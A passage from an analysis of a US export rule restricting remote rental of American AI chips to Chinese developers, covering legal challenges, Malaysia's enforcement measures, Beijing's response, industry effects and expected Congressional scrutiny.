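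Challenging the rule directly would be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company could argue that BIS had exceeded its powers entirely, as Anthropic's customer did in June, or make the same argument in its defence if BIS tried to fine it. Until a court rules, foreign operators that want more American chips have good reason to comply, even though it might strike the rule down.

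### Host countries and Beijing

Malaysia began tightening its own rules before the announcement. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. The week before BIS acted, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records would help to find missing chips, because it would be suspicious if a data centre reported 5,000 chips but used only enough electricity to run 500. However, the records would not show who rents the chips that are running.

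For host governments, enforcing the American rule means turning away some of the Chinese tenants who helped pay for the data-centre boom. Governments that don't enforce it risk more, since BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse place in its country groups. Malaysia or Thailand could reasonably object that the United States is asking them to police a service it treated as legal for 17 years.

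The remote-access rule takes away computing power that Chinese developers use for training, the work for which Huawei's chips are least suited. But it sends some customers back to Huawei, which is what Beijing wanted when it held up the H200s. China has bargained away US controls before, as with the affiliates rule, so this rule is an obvious candidate for the next round of talks.

### Industry and supporters of tighter controls

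If Nvidia's order backlog protects its revenue, as the company expects, the chips will go to other customers, and the financial loss will fall mainly on data centres that planned around Chinese tenants. Katten considers continued access to American chips good news for operators in allied countries. Morrison Foerster names the 12-million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for the industry's comments. Because the limit is fixed, it will get tighter as chips improve, even if BIS takes no action. It already equals only about 220 B300s, a chip from 2025.

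The rule gives supporters of tighter controls the measure they had long asked for, but it leaves much to BIS's discretion. BIS approved nearly 880,000 H200-class chips for China in six months under case-by-case review, so the same procedure could let most of the large rentals continue. Some defenders of renting would welcome that, because a Chinese company can lose rented chips at a day's notice but keeps any H200s it buys, and because rental income goes to businesses that depend on American suppliers.

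Congress may press BIS to publish how it uses this discretion. Lau and colleagues report that the Huang affair led both parties to criticise the administration's chip policy. The Democrats, who won both houses in November, have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports. They take control of the committees in January, about six weeks before existing data centres need licences.
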